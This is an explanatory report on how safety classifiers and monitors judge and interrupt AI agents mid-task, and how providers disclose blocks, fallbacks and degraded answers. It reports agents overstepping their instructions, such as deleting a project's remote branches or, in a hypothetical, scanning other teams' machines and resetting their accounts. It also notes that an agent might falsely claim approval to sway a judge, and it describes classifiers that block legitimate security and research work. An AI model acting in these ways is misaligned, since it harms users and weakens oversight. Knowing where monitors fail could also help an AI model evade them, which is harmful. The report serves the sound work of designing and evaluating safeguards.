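# Safety Classifiers That Interrupt AI Agents, and Whether Users Should Be Told

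## What is a safety classifier, and where does it sit in an agent's session?

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from an AI model, that labels requests to the model, its output or its actions as allowed or not allowed. AI companies run these classifiers because models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes comply anyway, and because some people work hard to get around that training. When a classifier flags something, the company can stop the answer, pass the request to a weaker model, weaken the answer or just keep a record.

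In a chat, the user usually loses one answer to a mistaken block. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and opening files, and a classifier can fire at any step. The person who set the task may be away from the screen when this happens, and the company may or may not tell them.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Researchers often use the term "guard model" instead, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines as an auxiliary model that assesses the main model's inputs or outputs without modifying that model. Product documentation also uses the terms guardrails, safeguards and content filters, which can cover other controls too. Most classifiers read text, but a probe is a small classifier that takes little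 compute and reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness sends the user's instruction to the model, together with a list of the tools it may use.
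2. The model replies with a final message or with a tool call, which is a request to run a certain command or open a certain file.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to everything that came before.
4. The harness sends the whole record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call in it.

One user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each new request to the model includes the conversation so far (the harness replaces older parts with a summary when it grows too long). So late in a session, most of the model's input is text the user never wrote, such as file contents, command output, and web pages.

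Bolin and Anthropic use the word "turn" differently. For Bolin, a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply, including all the tool calls in between. In the documentation for its agent toolkit, Anthropic uses the word for a single pass through the loop. To avoid confusion, this report calls a single pass a "step". A session is one continuous run, with all its messages, tool calls and results.

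Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why logins fail on a server that she owns. The agent reads the application's logs and configuration, then tests the database. By step 22, it has found that a separate authentication service isn't replying to the login page. At step 23, it runs a network scan, trying each of the server's ports (the numbered channels on which programs accept connections) to see which ones answer. This is a sensible way to find a service that is listening on the wrong port. But intruders also begin this way, and the scan command doesn't show who owns the server. Anthropic's launch announcement lists reconnaissance and discovery among the parts of a cyberattack, and the company designed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to cover offensive tasks in that broad sense.

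### Where a check can sit

Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan an agent at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The company's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such controls, adds points such as the agent's start-up and shutdown, for a total of eight. Five positions are enough to follow a classifier through a session.

The user's input is the oldest and simplest place to put a classifier. A classifier there checks the developer's opening request, which is harmless, and lets it through. It may never check anything else. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails in the company's agent toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain, so they do not cover the instructions that agent passes to others.

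A second check can read the text that tools return. It usually looks for prompt injection, which is instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or file to take over the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers stand in for a human who approves commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe checks each tool result and, if the text looks like a hijacking attempt, adds a warning before the agent reads it. Misuse classifiers also check material the user did not type. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that files, search results, connected services and memory can all trigger a block. An old penetration-test report in the developer's documentation folder might trigger one at step 5, long before any scan.

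The third position is the model's output as it streams. Models produce text in small pieces, called tokens, and the service passes them on as they appear. A classifier running alongside can cut the answer off partway, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial output. An agent's output includes its tool calls, so a streaming check could catch the scan command while the model is still writing it.

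A classifier can next check the proposed action, with the harness holding the tool call until the classifier returns a verdict. Auto mode does this for actions that could do some damage, using a fast filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Reading files and editing inside the project skip the classifier. For authorised security work, OpenAI advises developers to compare each sensitive call with a written scope before it runs, checking the target, the action, the identity behind it and the agreed time window. The developer's scan would pass this check if the scope listed her server. A provider's general-purpose classifier normally has no written scope to check against.

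In the last position, the classifier reads the whole session so far. *Agent Safety From Within* points out that single items can mislead, because safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate to each other. *StepGuard* (2026) precisely distinguishes judging an action from judging a session. Before step 23 runs, a guard model can have the user's request, the available tools, the 22 earlier actions and their results, and the proposed action. It cannot have the result of the scan or anything the agent does with it. A check on the completed session has both, but comes too late to prevent the scan. *StepGuard* also separates the presence of a risk from an unsafe outcome. A session that contains a planted instruction can still be safe if the agent recognised the instruction and handled it correctly.

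*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues for a single check of the full session just before the agent delivers its final reply, because checking every tool call makes the agent noticeably slower. The point about speed is fair, but a final check suits harms that lie in the answer, such as a dangerous recipe, much better than harms that lie in the actions, because withholding the reply does not restore a deleted database. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* concludes that no single control can catch every issue. It recommends layering controls before actions, during execution and across steps, with the most reliable ones where the stakes are high or the action is irreversible.

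### A block is different from a refusal

When a model declines a request itself, it says so in an ordinary reply, as it was trained to do. A classifier's block comes from outside the model and may stop it partway through an answer it would otherwise have finished.

A programmer can easily tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases: a classifier's stop is returned with `stop_reason` set to "refusal", an input that fails validation as a 400-range error, and the model's own refusal as standard text.

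The user has a harder time recognizing a classifier's block, partly because its technical label is "refusal", which is also the everyday word for the model declining a request. The block also arrives as a successful response, with the same status code as a normal answer, so software that watches only for errors will miss it. The software's developer determines what the user then sees. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic told developers that a refusal included no message and that they had to supply one for their users. The current version adds a category and an explanation.

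Even an explicit message can leave unclear what blocked the request. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces one he received in Claude Code. It opens with "API Error" and continues "Claude Code is unable to respond to this request". It then mentions restrictions on cyber content and links to a form for verified security users, but does not mention that a separate system made the decision. A reader could take the block for a technical fault or the model's own decision.

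The block may come from the company hosting the model rather than its developer. Google's cloud service hosts Anthropic's models and runs its own classifier on images in requests to detect suspected child sexual abuse material, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. This classifier is separate from Anthropic's filters, and its blocks also return a success code.

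This distinction affects how developers can respond to a block. Anthropic advises them that resending a blocked request to the same model will usually produce another block, but that a different Claude model will usually answer it.

### What the provider can do

Suppose a classifier flags the scan at step 23. The provider has four possible responses.

The classifier can stop the work, either by ending the model's response or by rejecting the one tool call and letting the agent carry on. In OpenAI's toolkit, a tool guardrail can reject a call with a message or halt the run. After a rejection, the agent typically tries another approach, so the developer's agent might look for the missing service in a configuration file instead.

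One possible response to a flagged request is fallback, which hands the request to a different and usually less capable model. At launch, requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry fell back to Claude Opus 4.8.

The third response is degradation, in which the same model keeps answering but the provider deliberately makes it less effective. The developer would see an agent that keeps working but fails to find the fault, as they might if the problem were hard.

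Finally, the provider can log the event and do nothing else. Microsoft calls this "annotate", and Foundry offers it only for models; for agents, a control that detects a risk must also block. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes offline monitoring of the company's own internal agents, which is separate from the classifiers that block in real time. Unlike blocking, fallback and degradation, logging does not count as an intervention because it leaves the session unchanged.

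### Degrees of silence

When Fable 5 falls back to another model in Anthropic's own apps, the user gets full notice. They see a message that the model has switched, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. A provider can also give less notice than this, to varying degrees.

- There may be no signal at all. The provider intervenes, and neither the software nor any published document reveals it.
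- There may be a general disclosure in a document and nothing at the event. Anthropic took this course with one safeguard in Fable 5, which it replaced within days: the original system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), as Willison (2026) quotes it, announced that certain limits on AI-development work would "not be visible to the user".
- A signal may reach the software but not the person. The current system card for Fable 5, in which Anthropic describes the behaviour product by product, mentions interfaces where fallback is automatic and the system emits a "session event", a record for programs to read. Whether a human ever sees it depends on the program.
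- There may be a signal without a reason. In Anthropic's programming interface, the category and the explanation are both empty when a block does not match a named policy area.

The first three are silent interventions from the developer's point of view, because nobody tells her about them at the time. The fourth is a notice, but a poor one.

Software-only signals can also become fewer as a session goes on. If the developer has switched fallback on, Anthropic's interface can send requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour after a conversation first falls back. Those later responses carry no handoff marker, because no model declined a request at that step. The model's name and the usage record still show the change, but if the harness displays neither, the developer could watch steps 24 to 60 without learning that a different model is doing the work.

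### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags, like the login session. A false negative is a harmful item that it misses. The item can be a request, an action or a whole session, so anyone reporting a rate needs to say which. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 sessions, 50 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
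| Harmful sessions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless sessions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All sessions | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the classifier flags, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful sessions that it misses, here 5 of 50, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 45 of 244, or about 18%. More than four out of five flagged sessions are harmless, even though the classifier flags only 2% of harmless sessions, because harmful sessions are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 sessions were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 70%.

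Published figures do not always fit these definitions. Anthropic stated at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is the share of all sessions flagged, both harmful and harmless (2.4% in the table), so precision cannot be calculated from it. The figures for auto mode count actions rather than sessions, and a long session gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake.

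People can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a case where the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. That scope deliberately includes "dual-use" work, which can serve good or bad ends, so a vaccine researcher's virology request that triggers a fallback may count as a correct detection. By the plainer definition, it is a false positive because she has done nothing harmful. The login scan raises the same difficulty. Anthropic blocks some high-risk cybersecurity work on its Opus and Sonnet models while acknowledging that it has legitimate defensive uses. If a provider's policy covers network scanning, the provider could count step 23 as a success in its own statistics.

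## How does a classifier judge a task that is still under way?

A classifier that checks the developer's network scan at step 23 has to judge an unfinished record. It also has to be cheap to run, because the provider cannot afford to use a large model on all the text that passes through its service. Anthropic's main solution is a two-stage design, in which a very cheap check covers everything and a more expensive one covers only what looks suspicious. The company built it for chat and later adapted it for agents.

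### The two-stage design

The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used two classifiers and had no stages. One checked the user's input. The other checked the answer as the main model produced it and estimated, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system cut the answer off. The training started from a list of plain-language rules, the "constitution", that set out which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of allowed and blocked content, and the team trained both classifiers on these examples.

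In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Neither classifier read the answer together with the question. An instruction to simmer a mixture for an hour could be for soup or for something dangerous, and the answer alone may not show which. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then reads the answer alongside it. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair.

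The team cut the cost by adding a first stage. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. Since a flag at the first stage only leads to a second look, the first stage can be wrong quite often without annoying many users. The team then swapped the small classifier for a probe. The final system works like this:

1. The main model computes its activations anyway while it writes. At every token, the probe multiplies those numbers by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is a score, higher for text that looks more harmful.
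2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so that one odd word cannot set it off.
3. When the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the purpose.
4. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the second classifier's score, and the total decides whether to block.

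The probe's score therefore still counts after the second classifier has read the exchange. In an invented example where positive scores mean harmful and the cut-off is zero, the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −2. The weighted total is 0.2, so the system blocks the exchange even though the second classifier rated it as probably harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found that the combination beats either classifier alone because the two make fairly independent mistakes. The probe needs the second classifier because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text-reading classifiers did.

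A probe's great advantage is that it needs little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

The table compares the four systems they tested. The first row is their rebuild of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% above.

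| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, when the classifiers gave verdicts but did not act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so roughly 1 escalation in 110 would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system added about 1% to the computing required. These figures are impressive, but they are for classifiers that cover chemical, biological,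 radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. The rates are also per query, so they give little idea of how often the same design would interrupt a long agent session on a more common subject.

Judging unfinished text also creates a problem in training. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict at every token whether the whole exchange would be labelled harmful. If two equally common exchanges open identically and only one later turns harmful, the best prediction during the shared opening is a 50% chance of harm, even though the opening contains nothing harmful.

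Cunningham and colleagues changed the probe's training so that each token is weighted by the exponential of its score. Tokens the probe scores as harmless then count for almost nothing, so it can score the opening as harmless in both exchanges without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, because in live use a single flag blocks everything after it.

The first 22 steps of the login session could equally be the start of a break-in, and a classifier trained in this way should let them pass. It is less clear how well the method works on such sessions. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers, and an agent that reads large files can exceed that length early in its work.

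### Evidence builds up over a session

Anthropic applied the same design to cybersecurity for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained language-model classifier, whose output is combined with the probe's to determine whether to block the conversation.

The training data began with harmful cybersecurity exchanges. Anthropic added variants modelled on the jailbreaks that concerned it most, and attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, reasoning that these make widespread abuse possible. The company acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch the model sooner, and that it would work on precision afterwards.

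Long tasks need their own training data because most steps in an attack, such as a port scan, are weak evidence when taken alone. A scan, a search through configuration files and a series of password attempts, all against a machine that the user never mentioned, are together much stronger evidence. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that tested the classifiers, spent about 20 hours on a task that involved creating ransomware. It reported that the classifiers detected both risky keywords and the broader pattern "once enough pieces appeared together".

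ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far an agent can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, gives an idea of how long this takes. Its 41 flaws all come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It has up to 300 turns to earn as many as 16 "capability flags", which range from reproducing a crash to running code of the agent's choice. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns.

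If the classifier flags a harmful user's task at step 27, the agent has already used 9% of its allowance. By then it may have reproduced the crash, as an engineer would to confirm a bug, but we can't tell from the average how far it got. Whatever it produced before the flag remains in the session. Opus 4.8 then takes over. Working alone, it captured 5.56 capability flags on average, compared with 10.75 for the same model as Fable 5 but without safeguards. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no advantage over Opus 4.8 on such tasks. However, it reported no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 with the safeguards on, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the first 27 steps help a harmful user.

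A delay of this length is tolerable when the harm takes hundreds of steps to build, but the classifier would act too late to stop an agent that deletes a database at step 10.

When the work is harmless, the same delay makes a mistaken block more disruptive. A block on the first request loses the user a few seconds, but one at step 27 makes them lose their place in an investigation, after 26 steps without warning. ExploitBench cannot measure how often this happens because every task in it is an attack, so a classifier that flagged every long session involving a debugger would score just as well.

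More context should help harmless users too. By step 23 of the login session, the record shows the developer's request, the failed logins and the service's failure to reply, all of which explain the scan. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the classifier gives these facts enough weight. ALICE, another firm that tested the safeguards, found that they blocked borderline dual-use work inconsistently, so the developer could not reliably predict whether her scan would be blocked.

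### Auto mode judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode also has two stages, but it looks for actions that go beyond what the user wanted, whereas Fable 5's cyber classifiers look for misuse, possibly by the user. Auto mode therefore judges the agent's actions against the user's own words. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote copy of the project.

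The first stage is a language model that reads the session and answers with a single token, yes or no. It has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer alone determines the verdict. In the constitutional classifiers, the probe's output also counts toward the final verdict.

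The harness passes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to the classifier, but removes everything the agent wrote in prose. An agent that is about to overstep might write that the user had already approved the action, or that the files it wants to delete are its own, and such explanations could sway the classifier.

The harness also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker's planted instructions would arrive in them. Without those results, if the agent cancels a job using a number the user never gave, the judge cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up.

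When Anthropic also gave the judge the agent's prose and the tool results, the judge did worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer record can contain more of the agent's own framing. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

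| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 19 in 20 of the false positives but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false-positive rate is based on far more data, but it is a rate per action, and a session can include many actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions, although some of those denials were presumably correct.

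In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The judge found wording that resembled consent but did not check whether it covered the action. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

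Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier now receives the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. This information gives the classifier context without letting the agent justify the action. Anthropic made the changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system with artificial examples. The share of all Apollo's attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%.

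Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative, which for most users is approving each command by hand. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, but the gap is large enough to suggest that asking a person at every step is a poor safeguard in long sessions.

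In the login session, the judge would receive the developer's request and 23 commands, but none of the log entries that make the scan a sensible next step. It would have to decide from her request whether she had authorised the scan. By default, auto mode trusts only the project the user is working in, and its instructions treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request that named the server and asked the agent to check its network services would probably cover the scan, but "Find out why logins fail" might not. If the judge wrongly denies an action, the agent usually has to retry only once.

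### When to intervene

A monitor can detect a danger correctly and still intervene at the wrong moment. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in every harmful session. The signal is the first step at which the risk shows in the record so far. The boundary is the step that breaks the rules. The last preventable step is the latest one at which intervening still prevents the harm. The intervention window runs from the signal to the last preventable step, inclusive. A harmless session has no window, so any intervention in it is a mistake.

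Changing a few facts would make the login session harmful. Suppose that at step 23 the agent scans other teams' machines without being asked. At step 26 it logs in to one of their databases with a password it found in a file. At step 28 it resets every account there, with no way to undo the change. The signal is then at step 23, the boundary is at step 26, and the last preventable step is step 28.

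StepSafe is a monitor that chooses between "continue", "ask" and "stop" before each action runs. During training it earns a score for every choice, and the best choice changes as the harm comes closer. Applied to the harmful version of the session, the scores are as follows:

| Step | What the agent proposes | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | Reading logs, testing its own database | +1 | −1 | −1 |
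| 23–25 | Scanning other teams' machines | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 26 | Logging in to another team's database | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 27 | Listing the accounts | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 28 | Resetting every account | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the original, harmless session, "continue" scores +1 at every step, including the scan at step 23. Even a question counts as an error, which is strict, but a question also halts the work if the developer has left her desk.

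Gu and colleagues tested StepSafe and other monitors on 4,033 recorded sessions from five benchmarks. The table shows a selection, including two sizes of StepSafe (4 and 8 billion parameters).

| Monitor | Harmful sessions not stopped in time | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe 8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
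| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe 4B | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% |

ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, which judge whole sessions, prevent the most harm, but they do so by flagging most harmless sessions too. Llama Guard 3, a general content filter, misses nearly half of the harm because harmful actions often look harmless as text. When missed harm and false alarms count equally, StepSafe does better than the other open monitors that Gu and colleagues tested, and two large general-purpose models do better still. None of these results would satisfy a user who runs an agent all day. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 11.5% would interrupt about one in nine harmless sessions, although the test sessions are probably harder to judge than everyday work.

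In 1,260 harmful sessions where the agent had acted at least once before the harm, the larger StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step 29.3% of the time. It intervened too late or not at all in 10.9% of sessions, and earlier in the rest. Some early interventions are useful, because asking a question when the signal appears may settle the matter. The monitor also has to distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones with the same task. In 327 such pairs, the smaller StepSafe judged both sessions correctly 75.5% of the time and flagged both 16.5% of the time.

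Part of the monitor's training targeted false alarms. The monitor used its own mistakes to write rules for when an apparent violation was harmless. A rule was kept only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the matched real violations. Adding these rules to the training raised the share of harmless sessions left alone from 77.1% to 80.0%.

These tests replay recordings, and each replay ends when the monitor sends the user a question or stops the agent. The tests therefore cannot show whether the user would have answered the question and let the agent finish.

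General-purpose models interrupt too early more often than too late. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 1,139 artificial sessions, each of which begins normally and ends in danger. In one session, the earliest signal is a warning that certain files are critical, and the trigger comes when the agent skips the confirmation and deletes them all. The window for interrupting opens at the signal and closes just before the trigger. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6% of sessions and too late in 0.44%.

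The best model tested, GPT-4o, stepped in at the right moment and named the right kind of risk in 40.74% of sessions, so the figure understates how often its timing alone was right. GPT-4o also wrote the first set of labels for the benchmark, which may have favoured it, although people checked the labels afterwards. The models tested are old by now. They include Gemini 3 Pro but none of the current leaders.

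A monitor that interrupts before the signal is stopping a session that still looks like ordinary work, so it would presumably also stop a harmless session with the same opening. Sun and colleagues suspected that certain words caused these early stops, so they replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran the test again. Gemini 2.5 Pro then stopped at the right moment in 115 sessions that it had previously stopped too early. QwQ-32B, an open model with a similar rate of early stops, made the same correction in only 27.

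Sun and colleagues conclude that the stronger model can follow a developing risk without alarming words, while the weaker one depends on them. But Gemini's 115 early stops disappeared when those words were removed, so it seems to have relied on them in those cases. "Port scan" may well be another such phrase.

Late in a task, a monitor needs a reliable record of what the user allowed at the start. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a small monitor for agents that operate phone apps. At every step, the monitor updates a short note of what the user authorised, what arrived from elsewhere without authorisation, and what the agent has already done. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send money to a number given in a WhatsApp message. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6, and presses "Send" at step 8 and "Confirm" at step 9.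 By step 6, the screen with the correct number has dropped out of the monitor's recent history, but the note still contains the number.

Zhang and colleagues also separate two labels that other monitors merge. "Unsafe" applies only to the action that commits the violation, here pressing "Confirm". "Block" is acceptable at any point from the first action that does not follow from the user's request, here choosing the wrong recipient, through the unsafe action. To step in before the violation, a monitor with a single label must treat preparation as unsafe, and it then learns to block harmless tasks that begin the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' test, OS-Sentinel, an earlier monitor that works this way, blocked 57.1% of the harmless sessions.

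The test, MobileVeto, pairs 210 harmful sessions with harmless ones in which the user authorised the operation. MobileGrail blocked 76.2% of the committing actions, compared with 64.5% for the same small model before training. Premature blocks fell from 58.6% of violations to 5.2%, and the share of harmless sessions with at least one block fell from 75.7% to 15.7%. Much of the benefit comes from the note of what the user authorised. In a test on 35 pairs of steps that differed only in authorisation, a version of the monitor judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs with the full record and in 7 without the authorisation part.

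Zhang and colleagues also ran the monitor live on 110 tasks. After each block, the agent received an explanation and could continue. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because attacks that the monitor interrupts before the final step count as partial. So a well-timed block can help the user finish, at least when the agent is under attack. But on a phone, even the fastest version took a median of 4.7 seconds to check each action, which adds nearly five minutes to a 60-step session.

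In the developer's case, these designs suggest comparing the scan's target with the server she named at the start. If they match, the agent should continue, because stopping it at step 23 would prevent no harm and would leave the fault unfound after 22 steps of useful work. In the harmful version, stopping the agent at step 29 would be too late to keep another team from being locked out of its accounts. Since a scan changes little and the reset changes a great deal, a monitor that is unsure at step 23 can ask or wait, provided that it will reliably stop the agent before step 28.

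Choosing the window is harder for a provider that screens for misuse. All three designs assume that the harm happens at a particular step, such as a payment or a deletion. An agent that develops an attack on a browser produces something useful to an attacker at many steps, and the damage may follow weeks later on someone else's computer. The provider never sees that damage, so it has to choose a point at which the work has become too dangerous to continue. The earlier it sets that point, the more ordinary debugging it interrupts.

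## What happens to the task when a classifier fires?

A classifier only produces a verdict. The provider's service turns the verdict into a response, and the harness handles that response, so the same verdict can briefly delay a task in one product and end it in another.

When Fable 5 launched, the handling of a flagged request depended on the interface. Anthropic's apps switched to an Opus model and notified the user. Some other interfaces also switched automatically and signaled it with a session event, and nobody could turn the switching off. The API blocked the request and switched models only if the developer had set up a fallback.

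App users could therefore keep working without doing anything, but a developer's agent stopped at the first block unless the developer had set up fallback. The fixed fallback kept unattended agents running but removed the option to stop, which some developers might prefer to hours of work by a weaker model.

### What the software receives

Refusals from Anthropic's programming interface, which arrive with the success code 200, carry their category and explanation in a field called `stop_details`. Anthropic advises developers to show the explanation to people but not to write programs that depend on its wording, which can change. There are five named categories:

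| Category | What it covers | Charged if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploit development and other cyber harm | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Work that could help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to write out the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

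Anthropic charges for early blocks in the three categories where it measures few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the classifier still pays for that request. If a block in any category comes partway through an answer, the developer pays for the input and the text produced so far.

The category also helps the developer decide what to try next, because `reasoning_extraction` has no recommended fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the example of a prompt asking the model to write its full chain of thought to an external output. In an agent, the cause may be a tool description with a field for the model's reasoning, in which case the developer has to reword it.

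Google's Gemini API similarly returns the finish reason `SAFETY`, instead of the usual `STOP`, when its safety filters stop an answer. Software that reads only the text may just find a short or empty answer.

### When the agent itself is the concern

OpenAI runs a monitor with a different purpose. According to its *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to check that the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions. It does not prove that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed.

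When this monitor blocks a request, the API returns an HTTP 403 error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The error can also arrive after the answer has started streaming, so a harness that checks for errors only at the start can miss it. OpenAI tells developers to stop dispatching actions for that conversation and not to retry the work automatically. It also tells them to keep the relevant records and show the error to the user or operator responsible for the task, who can compare what the agent did with what they wanted. The API has no general way to resume the conversation.

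Anthropic gives almost the opposite advice for its misuse classifiers, encouraging developers to send the blocked request to another model. Both policies make sense. A less capable model may be able to continue safely when the worry is that a very capable one could help an attacker. But if an agent has misunderstood an instruction and is deleting the wrong files, a second model working from the same record might keep deleting them.

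OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for a verdict, so a harmful action may be complete before the error arrives. Stopping the request does not undo the action. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that the system registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

The monitor's coverage also depends on which interface the developer uses and how they store the conversation, so two developers could run the same agent on the same task and get different protection. In OpenAI's Responses interface, the monitor can stop a conversation only if the developer uses one of three features that let the service recognise a continuing conversation. Otherwise, it can only send alerts to a receiver the developer has set up. It does not cover the Chat Completions interface.

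OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* distinguishes between paused and ended chats in ChatGPT and Codex. After a pause, the user can open "Review findings", read an explanation and, in some cases, let the agent continue. On mobile, or when a customer's agreement prevents OpenAI from retaining its data, the chat may end with no detailed explanation and no way to resume. Customers with strict privacy terms may therefore get less help working out what went wrong.

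A provider can also block just a single tool call. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent loop for the developer, a tool call that the server classifies as high-risk does not run, and Anthropic adds an artificial error result to the session instead. The agent can then react as it would to any other failed command.

### How an announced block gets lost

A harness that checks only for errors will miss Anthropic's blocks, and one that automatically retries after any error will do what OpenAI warns against.

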